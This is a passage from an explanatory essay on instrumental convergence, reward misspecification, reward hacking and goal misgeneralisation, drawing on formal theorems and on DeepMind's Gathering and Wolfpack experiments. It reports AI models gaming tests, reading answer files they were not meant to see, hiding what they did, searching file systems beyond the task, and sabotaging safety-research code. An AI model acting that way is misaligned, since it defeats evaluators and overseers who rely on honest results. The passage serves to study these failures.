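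In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random, and uses decision theory to ask what rationality alone would then favour. He finds tendencies towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He does not find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources, and he concludes that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

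Gallow and Turner agree about options, but conclusions about options don't automatically apply to resources. How much this matters depends on the world the agent is in. Money and energy come close to being pure options because their holders can turn them into so many other things, whereas an agent in Gathering can't exchange its apples for anything.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts instrumental convergence into a general decision-theoretic framework and concludes that there is at least some truth in it. But he doubts how much it can predict, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, it clearly gives more power. If one leads to a fleet of ships and the other to a seat in parliament, it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants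 to do.

Turner's theorems also concern optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, which a trained system may never find. The researchers present their work as a first step and expect others to extend the theory to learned policies.

### Taking from those one is indifferent to

Turner's theorems describe a single agent and treat anyone else as part of its surroundings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier addressed harm more directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), where they asked when an agent will take resources from a place it does not care about. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

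In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent can act in each region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. It acts in such a region only to get resources to use elsewhere.

They prove three theorems. The first considers what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back whatever resources it borrows and yields something extra. If such a plan exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it fits with a best overall plan, then at least one best overall plan takes resources from that region. The second theorem is stronger. If the extra resources let the agent reach a better result elsewhere than it could reach without them, then *every* best plan takes resources from the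 region. The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Write *Δ* for the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's total score. Every best plan still takes resources from it when

$$U_{\text{with}} > U_{\text{without}}+\Delta$$

where the two *U*s are the best scores the agent can reach elsewhere with and without the region's resources.

Their "Bit Universe" makes this concrete. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's own region reads 0000 and a neighbouring region, to which it is indifferent, reads 1011. Using only its own region, it can score at most 2, by burning two bits to flip the other two. If it burns all four of its neighbour's bits, it can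 flip all of its own and score 4, so it does better by destroying the neighbouring region for energy.

If the agent has some concern for its neighbour, so that each 1 in the neighbouring region counts for 0.1, that region can make a difference of at most 0.4. Since 4 is more than 2.4, the third theorem still guarantees that the agent burns something there. The theorem no longer guarantees this when each of the neighbour's 1s counts for 0.5 or more, but the agent may still burn some of the neighbour's bits. At 0.6, it does best by destroying two of the neighbour's four bits and one of its own, which leaves a total score of 4.2. An agent that cares about a region may also rearrange it, because it wants 1s there regardless of the pattern the inhabitants had chosen. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that human preferences are unlikely to survive such an agent, whether or not it cares about the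 human region.

The mathematics is simple, and the paper says its theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The model is useful because it shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on. It assumes an agent that maximises perfectly and can predict what its actions will lead to, and regions that affect each other only through the agent's resources. Other agents appear only as part of that prediction. If anyone in the neighbouring region bargains, hides or fights back, the model includes this only as a change in the resources the agent needs to take the bits.

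The conclusion is also only that the agent will do something in the region that yields resources, not that it will destroy the region. This could include trading with the inhabitants, if trade yielded more resources than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this and say their model predicts trade in exactly those circumstances.

### When one agent's control costs another

None of this shows that one agent's power comes at another's expense. Edouard Harris examined that question in *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a 2022 series of posts on whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. The series extends Turner's measure of POWER to situations with two agents and applies it in several small simulated environments. This makes it possible to measure two kinds of alignment separately. Two agents have aligned final goals if they value the same outcomes,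 and aligned instrumental goals if the situations that give one of them more power also give the other more.

The main finding in *Summary of the sequence* is that agents with unrelated final goals tend to have misaligned instrumental goals. Even when their final goals were not opposed, the simulated agents tended to compete unless the experimenters made an effort to align those goals.

For example, suppose two agents share a room with a thermostat that has three settings. Each agent's value for each setting is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent that controls the thermostat picks its favourite setting and gets 0.75 on average. That setting is worth 0.5 on average to the other agent. Control is therefore worth an extra 0.25 to either agent, but only one can have it. Both would average 0.75 if they had the same values, or if they had different values but separate rooms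 and thermostats.

Unrelated goals lead to competition when the agents depend on the same thing and only one can direct it. The apple game meets this condition when apples are scarce, but much of ordinary life doesn't. This is one reason to be careful with Harris's result, since agents in a small simulated world may interfere with each other more often than they would in a large one. Harris also agreed with a commenter that the human-AI set-up usefully models the limit, where the AI's advantage is overwhelming, but not the transition towards it.

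### Trade, coexistence or force

An agent can regard others as obstacles and still do better by cooperating with them than by fighting them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AI aggression depends mainly on what the AI expects from cooperation compared with conflict. An AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less dangerous than Omohundro's analysis suggests, because it is less likely to win and therefore has less motive to try.

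Suppose the two agents in the thermostat example agree to use whichever setting has the highest combined value. Each then gets 0.675 on average. If they fight for control with even odds, each can expect 0.625, so the agreement is better for both even if the fight does no damage. An agent does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 70%. If the winner destroys the loser, leaving it with nothing, that threshold rises to 90%. Any damage done in the fight would raise it further.

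Some critics have gone beyond Shulman and argued that peace is the normal result for intelligent agents. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, for example, held that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, so capable machines would behave ethically out of self-interest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this works only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, a reasonable assumption as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" could take more than it would get by trading. The agreement over the thermostat fails for the same reason, since an agent that is certain to win gets 0.75 by taking control and only 0.675 by keeping the agreement.

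Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant elsewhere that powerful machines would leave people alone. The reply here is stronger. Plentiful energy in the asteroid belt does not stop an agent from taking energy from Earth as well. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one has to show that Earth's resources are not worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times that in living matter. Their reply assumes an agent that always has a use for more resources, which Bostrom's argument about technology was meant to establish.

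Even an agent that is sure to win does not automatically gain by eliminating the loser. In the thermostat example, the winner benefits from holding the control and gains nothing from the other agent's absence. Elimination helps only if the loser might take the control back, or if the loser's body or territory contains something the winner can use. Bostrom mentions both conditions when he describes humans as threats and as physical resources, but no theorem shows that they usually hold. Turner and colleagues prove that options are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent's indifference to a region will not protect it if its resources are worth the effort of taking. Whether taking them requires removing anyone depends on facts that both sets of theorems leave to the modeller.

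Intelligent agents might also change those facts by making commitments. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent in a conflict might benefit from rewriting its own utility function to value retribution, even when retribution harms the agent itself, and then showing the new function to its adversary. This makes the threat credible and gives the adversary a reason to hold back. Bostrom describes a friendlier version, in which an agent makes keeping its past promises a final goal and lets others verify this, so that it doesn't miss out on good deals. Both are exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals from change, and both would make it easier for agents that can inspect each other to stay at peace.

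Without such commitments, agents stay at peace only while it benefits them. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to gain more by destroying its partners. Tarsney likewise finds that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents close to absolute power than that of other agents. For agents of roughly equal strength, the outcome depends on which bargains they can make. Gathering cannot test this because none of its eight actions lets a player make an offer.

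## How a stated goal differs from the intended one

Omohundro's chess robot is willing to kill because its utility function gives murder no weight. No designer would want that, but a designer could easily write such a function. It is much easier to state what a machine should achieve than to list everything it should leave alone.

### Why designers leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write a contract that covers every circumstance. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas are rotten.

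Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions. People can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through the unlikely ones takes time. Some things that matter are hard to observe or describe, and others nobody knows how to train a system to respect. A designer may also leave a gap deliberately, planning to revise the reward function after seeing how the system behaves. The grower who scores her two picking machines on apples alone may never have imagined that one could disable the other, or she may have decided that detecting it would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

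Rewarding only what is easy to measure can also damage the parts of a job that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. This resembles the apple game because the mechanics' pay does not depend on what the customers lose.

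### What optimisation does to whatever is missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this loss mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a reward function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

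Their first theorem states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward, so the process would not yet have settled.

A small example shows what this does to the designer. Suppose she values both the apples her agent collects, *a*, and a rival's access to the orchard, *b*. The two compete for 10 units of some resource, so *a* + *b* = 10, and the true value to her is

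$$V=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. She rewards the agent only for *a*. The agent starts with 2 units of apples, while the rival has 8 units of access.

| Apples *a* (the reward) | Rival's access *b* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the agent does what she hoped, because apples are the scarcer of the two things she values. Beyond (5, 5), she loses more from reduced access than she gains from each unit of apples. At (8, 2), the agent's reward has quadrupled, but she is no better off than at the start. The final unit, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), leaves her 0.84 worse off, more than three times what she gained between the start and (5, 5).

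Early improvement can therefore hide later harm. If she tests the agent when *a* is 5, both the reward and the true value have gone up. After that the reward keeps rising, so she can't tell from the reward alone that the true value has passed its peak.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimising an incomplete reward function will eventually push the value to the person below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises the reward. The theorem also requires, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when attributes have diminishing returns or become harder to increase. The orchard example shows value rising and then falling, but the loss is limited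 because the rival can't have less than no access.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is hard to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then drops. This happens whichever two attributes they reward.

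The theorem assumes that reducing one attribute always frees something for another. That holds in an orchard where apples are scarce, but not in one where they are plentiful, and there the omission does no damage. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises to the end. In the table, an agent that stops anywhere between 2 and 8 units of apples leaves the designer better off than she was before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with work on limiting how strongly a system optimises.

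Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one remedy in which the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. But in the orchard all 10 units are already in use, so an agent that must leave *b* at 8 can't raise *a*. If the rival had 6 units and 2 lay idle, the agent could raise *a* from 2 to 4, and the true value would rise from 3.86 to 4.45. The researchers also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

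Another remedy is to keep revising the reward function. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes she most wants to increase at that point, relative to the resources they require. In the orchard, she would reward apples until the agent reached (5, 5) and then stop it. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for her to react, reduces attributes left out of the reward only when it gains something by doing so, and doesn't interfere with her ability to revise its objective. She must also know how much she values each attribute, so this remedy helps a designer who couldn't write everything down more than one who never thought of the rival.

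Combining the two remedies guarantees the best possible outcome in the model. At each stage, the designer rewards the attribute she most wants more of together with the one she least wants more of, and the robot holds everything else constant. The orchard has only two attributes, so combining the remedies there means writing the complete objective.

### How human agreements cope with their gaps

Contracts work tolerably well even though they are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from other AI researchers, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. The robot takes no account of the vase because it is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things. A human worker paid per box walks around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it.

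A worker avoids breaking a vase because her contract includes implied terms. If she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she might also feel ashamed. Courts and custom settle what the written agreement leaves open, and both parties know this when they sign.

A designer can't simply copy these norms into a machine, because they depend so much on context. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want machines that can predict what a community would judge to be wrong and count that judgement as a loss. They compare this loss to human guilt and shame, so it resembles the "guilt module" that Loukides thought did not exist. They conjecture that any robust solution will need this ability, but they don't build such a machine.

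A system may be able to state what its instructions imply without acting on it. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested language models on difficult tasks with a file containing the answer within reach. The instructions did not expressly forbid using it. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian-language account of the test, OpenAI's Astra cheated least, in 48.2% of trials, and Grok 4.6 most, in 81.5%. In one trial, Anthropic's Opus failed seven times to design a protein and then came across another agent's finished calculations. It wrote in its log that it shouldn't look at them or copy them, and a second later it opened the file.

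### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumptions about limited resources and ask when it could ever be harmful to increase an imperfect reward. They call the reward function in use the proxy, and the one that captures what the designer wants the true reward. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

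$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where *J* is the total reward a policy can expect. Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse, as the move from (5, 5) to (8, 2) does in the orchard.

The main example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy and her true goal form a hackable pair, because the proxy favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which together matter more to her. If she rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for a neglected kitchen. Roughly, she can safely leave things out as long as all of them together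 matter no more than any single thing she includes.

That reassurance no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, with a robot that cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first robot 0.1 and the second 0, while the true reward gives them 0.1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is possible, a proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that come close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes between policies.

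"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable if the true reward covers everything people value. The paper stresses that a hackable proxy need not lead to any actual hacking, and it calls its own definition "arguably too strict". The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even if no learner would ever find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

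*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to everyday use. The definition assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. An agent is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy achieves. If the base policy in the orchard is the starting point of (2, 8), an agent that stops at (7, 3) is not hacking, since the designer still gets 4.38, but an agent that continues to (10, 0) is.

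Experiments suggest that optimising a faulty proxy can lead to reward hacking, but not always. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and others constructed faulty proxies for several environments. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### The boat, the block and the coding tests

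Reward hacking is closely related to what DeepMind researchers call specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples when they published *Specification gaming* (2020).

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best-known examples, a boat race. In the video game CoastRunners, players understand that they should finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna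 and colleagues blame badly designed reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for steps towards a goal.

In another case from the catalogue, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. A better specification would have required the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

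They also note that gaming can be a good sign when the aim is to test a learning algorithm, because the agent has found a new way to get reward, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants the blocks stacked. Better algorithms can make the problem worse, since they may find loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

Recent language models do similar things in coding tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. OpenAI had to approve the report, so the finding was probably not exaggerated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, found answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

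METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 could complete half the time, judging length by how long the task takes a person. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, which gave about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models and tests. The security company Gray Swan later found it in 0.8% of trials with GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that some that almost never used exploits on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on an easy test is weak evidence that the rate will be low on a hard one.

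### Omission, misstatement and misgeneralisation

A stated goal can differ from the intended one because it leaves something out or because it measures the wrong thing. The grower's reward function counts apples, which she wants, but leaves out the other machine, which she also cares about. A reward function based on the height of a block's bottom face measures the wrong thing, because that height is a poor measure of stacking. The boat race had both problems, since points were a poor measure of racing and the agent could crash into other boats and still get a higher score.

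Even with a correct reward function, an agent may learn to pursue a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, demonstrate this with a different apple-gathering game, in which an agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which protect it but earn nothing. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

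Getting a shield is an instrumental goal, and the agent kept pursuing it after it had stopped being useful. Similarly, an agent that learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce might keep tagging them when apples were plentiful.

One can tell misgeneralisation from a faulty reward function by checking whether the unwanted behaviour earned more reward than the intended behaviour would have. The circling boat earned more than it could have by finishing the race, so its reward function was faulty. The shield collector earned less than it could have, so the cause lay elsewhere, and rewriting the reward function would not have addressed it. More varied training solved the problem. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

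*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have several of these faults, and a faulty reward may even cause misgeneralisation. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then, in some cases, across the whole file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments where the answer did leak and passing the tests earned the reward. That would explain why they kept searching when there was no answer to find, but Gui infers it from the models' behaviour after training, not from a record of the training itself.

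Anthropic has studied more directly how far such habits spread, with mixed results. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat. It also became deceptive and tried to sabotage code for safety research, though it hadn't been trained to do either. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks it could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless researchers presented a harmful request as something a grader would score.

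As DeepMind ran it, Gathering has none of these faults. Leibo and colleagues put the beam in the game to study conflict, so an agent that used it was not exploiting a bug. The reward measured apples accurately, and tagging the other player increased an agent's reward when apples were scarce. But for anyone who wants both players to prosper, the game is a clear example of a harmful omission, because the reward function gave the agents no reason to hold back.

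## Training experiments that varied the world and the learner

The reward function did not penalize DeepMind's agents for firing in any version of Gathering, yet in some versions they seldom fired. Leibo and colleagues kept the reward at one point per apple throughout. They varied how long an apple takes to regrow and how long a tagged player stays out, and then three features of the learner. In each version, two agents trained for 40 million steps in games of 1,000 steps. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience.

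The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam, so a miss counted as much as a hit. This rate would not fall to zero during training, because the agents kept choosing at random among their eight actions about a tenth of the time. Even an agent that had learned not to use the beam would fire about once in 80 steps, or a dozen times a game.

As the orchard calculation predicts, agents fired more when apples were scarcer or removal times were longer. The differences between versions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

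### From policies to payoffs

A count of shots doesn't show whether shooting was worthwhile. To find out, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs *R*, *P*, *T* and *S* by matching trained policies against each other:

1. They took policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removal times as the cooperators, and policies from versions with scarce apples and long removal times as the defectors.
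2. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each side and played them against each other for one game in the version they wanted to classify.
3. They entered the apples each player collected in the matching cell of a payoff table.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, then did the same for the next version.

Some versions were not social dilemmas, either because mutual peace was no better than mutual fighting or because neither greed nor fear was present. Most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which the aggressive policy collected more apples than the peaceful one whether the rival was aggressive or peaceful. The shooting was therefore more than a habit left over from training.

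However, the method compares only two kinds of policy. The cooperators were trained in versions of the game where they had little need to dodge a beam. A policy that dodged well and never fired might have done better than either, but the payoff table doesn't include one.

### Foresight, experience and network size

Agents with a higher discount factor fired more. The orchard calculation predicts this, because the benefit of firing comes late. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack.

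Patience can have the opposite effect in games where defecting brings an immediate reward, such as the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study of that game in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperating agents until every agent cooperated.

The second feature the researchers varied was the size of the store of past experience from which each agent learned. By default it held the most recent 100,000 steps, and they compared this with a store of a million. Agents with the larger store fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store contains more encounters with the rival, and that this extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. If so, each attack would take longer to succeed, and in the orchard attacking stops being worthwhile once aiming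 takes too long.

Third, the researchers varied the size of the network, which they treat as a rough stand-in for cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more, and in their summary for general readers Leibo and colleagues report that this held at every level of scarcity. They explain that tagging is harder to learn than picking apples. An agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. An agent with a small network may learn to pick apples without ever getting good at tagging.

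Quartz reported that more intelligent networks became aggressive sooner in competitive situations where aggression pays, which fairly describes the effect of network size in Gathering. Quartz also said the behaviour raised questions about a general link between intelligence and aggression, but the second game in the same research paper gives a reason to doubt such a link.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance of it, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets less than each wolf gets when both are within the radius. In the game's story, two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one.

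Defecting here means hunting alone, and the researchers measured it as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. They varied the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture, and increasing either one led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other before closing in.

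Leibo and colleagues then varied the same three features of the learner as in Gathering.

| Change to the learner | Shooting in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

Network size is the only change that had opposite effects in the two games. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner, but hunting together requires coordination. Cooperation is therefore the harder policy to learn in that game, and larger networks learned it better. This explanation fits both games, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They could have done so by, for instance, giving small networks in Gathering a beam that aims itself.

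A larger network had different effects in the apple-gathering game and Wolfpack, which the payoffs alone would not have revealed. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. Someone who knew only that a version of each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma would have expected the same effect in both.

In Gathering, agents with more foresight or a larger network fired more, but agents with more experience to learn from fired less. The results therefore contradict the idea that more capable agents are simply more aggressive. "Capable" can refer to any of these traits, and they need not go together.

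Scarcity may also determine whether more sophisticated agents do better as a group. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models decide in each round whether to use a shared resource that could serve one to six of them. Compared with simple agents that each flipped a weighted coin, varied models that adapted to their results overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half the group and less often when it could serve clearly more than half.

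When the resource had room for only one agent, adaptive models that also formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Seven simple agents that each tried to use it with a probability of one in seven would overload it about 26% of the time. The comparison favors the simple agents, because Johnson set that probability to exactly the share of agents that the resource could serve. The agents could not attack each other, so the experiment concerns crowding rather than aggression. But it shows the same kind of reversal, in which an improvement to the agents helps in one environment and hurts in another.

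### When tagging protected the supply

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained the same kind of learner in the original version of Harvest, where, unlike in Gathering, it could destroy the apple supply. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are within two squares, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If there are none, the chance is zero until the game restarts. An apple therefore takes an average of about 10 steps to grow in a rich patch and 100 in a poor one.

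One hit with the beam removes a player for 25 steps. An agent alone on the map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases, which *Gossip Agents* describes as background to its own experiment.

In the first phase, which lasted about 900 games, the agents were bad at picking apples and the supply stayed healthy. The beam gave them no benefit, and they soon stopped using it. In the second phase, they became so good at picking that they ruined the supply. At the worst point, they stripped the map about 500 steps into a game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

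The third phase began after about 1,500 games. The agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for the shooter. They then gradually began tagging when apples were less scarce too. Apples lasted the whole game because fewer players were picking at once, and the group's total rose to slightly above its original level.

Two further experiments tested whether exclusion protected the supply of apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended. When they let only one agent in twelve use it, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more than the others, who generally stripped the rest of the map, so exclusion there protected only the apples in its territory.

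Exclusion also made rewards less equal. On maps where walls enclosed each patch of apples and left a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a patch took most of the reward for a long time. On one such map, where one patch was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

The agents tagged each other more than was best for the group. By late in training, each agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. Some exclusion helped the group, but the group's total would have been highest if seven players had refrained from using the beam.

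Later work gives mixed support for the recovery. In one game from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests for multi-agent learning, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend. Agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they first learn to keep others out. But *Gossip Agents* repeated Harvest with ten independent learners rewarded only for apples and found no recovery. Their average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average time at which they collected apples fell from about step 480 to about step 260, which suggests that they were using up the supply earlier and earlier. Training ran past 5,000 games, so a lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the difference. The map or other details of the set-up may matter, and it would be unwise to assume that agents who overuse a resource will eventually fight their way back to a sustainable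 level.

### The reward as one cause among several

The reward was the same in every version of Gathering, so it can't determine the harm by itself. The changes to regrowth time and removal time are the clearest evidence, because they altered only the world. The effect of the discount factor is weaker evidence. Each apple still earned one point, but an agent maximises the discounted total, so changing the discount factor changes what it is maximising. Pairs of agents with large networks also fired more than pairs with small ones, even though the apples, beam and rewards were the same, which shows that an incentive to attack leads to attacks only if the learner can find and carry out a policy that takes advantage of it.

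This doesn't clear the reward function of blame. To test its contribution, researchers have to hold the world fixed and change the reward, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) did in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*. They rebuilt Gathering with a different learning algorithm, a regrowth time of 40 steps and a removal time of 20, and gave each agent the reward

$$r_i' = r_i + w\,r_j$$

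where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward from apples, *r*ⱼ is its rival's and *w* sets how much the rival's counts. With *w* at 0, as in the original game, training produced the policies they used as defectors. With *w* at 0.5, in the same world and with the same beam, it produced the policies they used as cooperators. When they matched blends of the two against each other, the payoffs again formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

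The reward and the world therefore cause the aggression together, and neither can be singled out as the real cause. In an orchard with scarce apples and a beam, the agents would have been more peaceful if the reward had counted the rival's apples. They would also have been more peaceful under the original reward if apples had been more plentiful.

This makes testing harder for a designer. Suppose the grower tests her two picking machines in a good year, when there is more fruit than either can carry. They leave each other alone, and she concludes that scoring them on the apples they pick is safe. In a poor year, under the same scoring, each machine may score higher by disabling the other. If the machines keep learning, they may also get better at it.

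The score may not show whether the players fight. In Gallego's ten-player version, the language models were instructed to maximise the average reward. Models that saw only this average after each attempt wrote elaborate combat routines into some programs, while models that also saw measures such as equality and peace wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. The harvests were almost the same. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the group collected 3.47 apples per step without the extra measures and 3.53 with them, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it collected 4.58 and 4.59.

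The combat in those programs is odd, because all ten players ran the same code and the score was their average. Removing one player to benefit another could raise the score only if it increased the total harvest, and Gallego describes the combat routines as wasting actions. The language models may have written them because combat is a familiar part of games with beams. If so, the objective allowed the harm without making it useful.

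### How far the results reach

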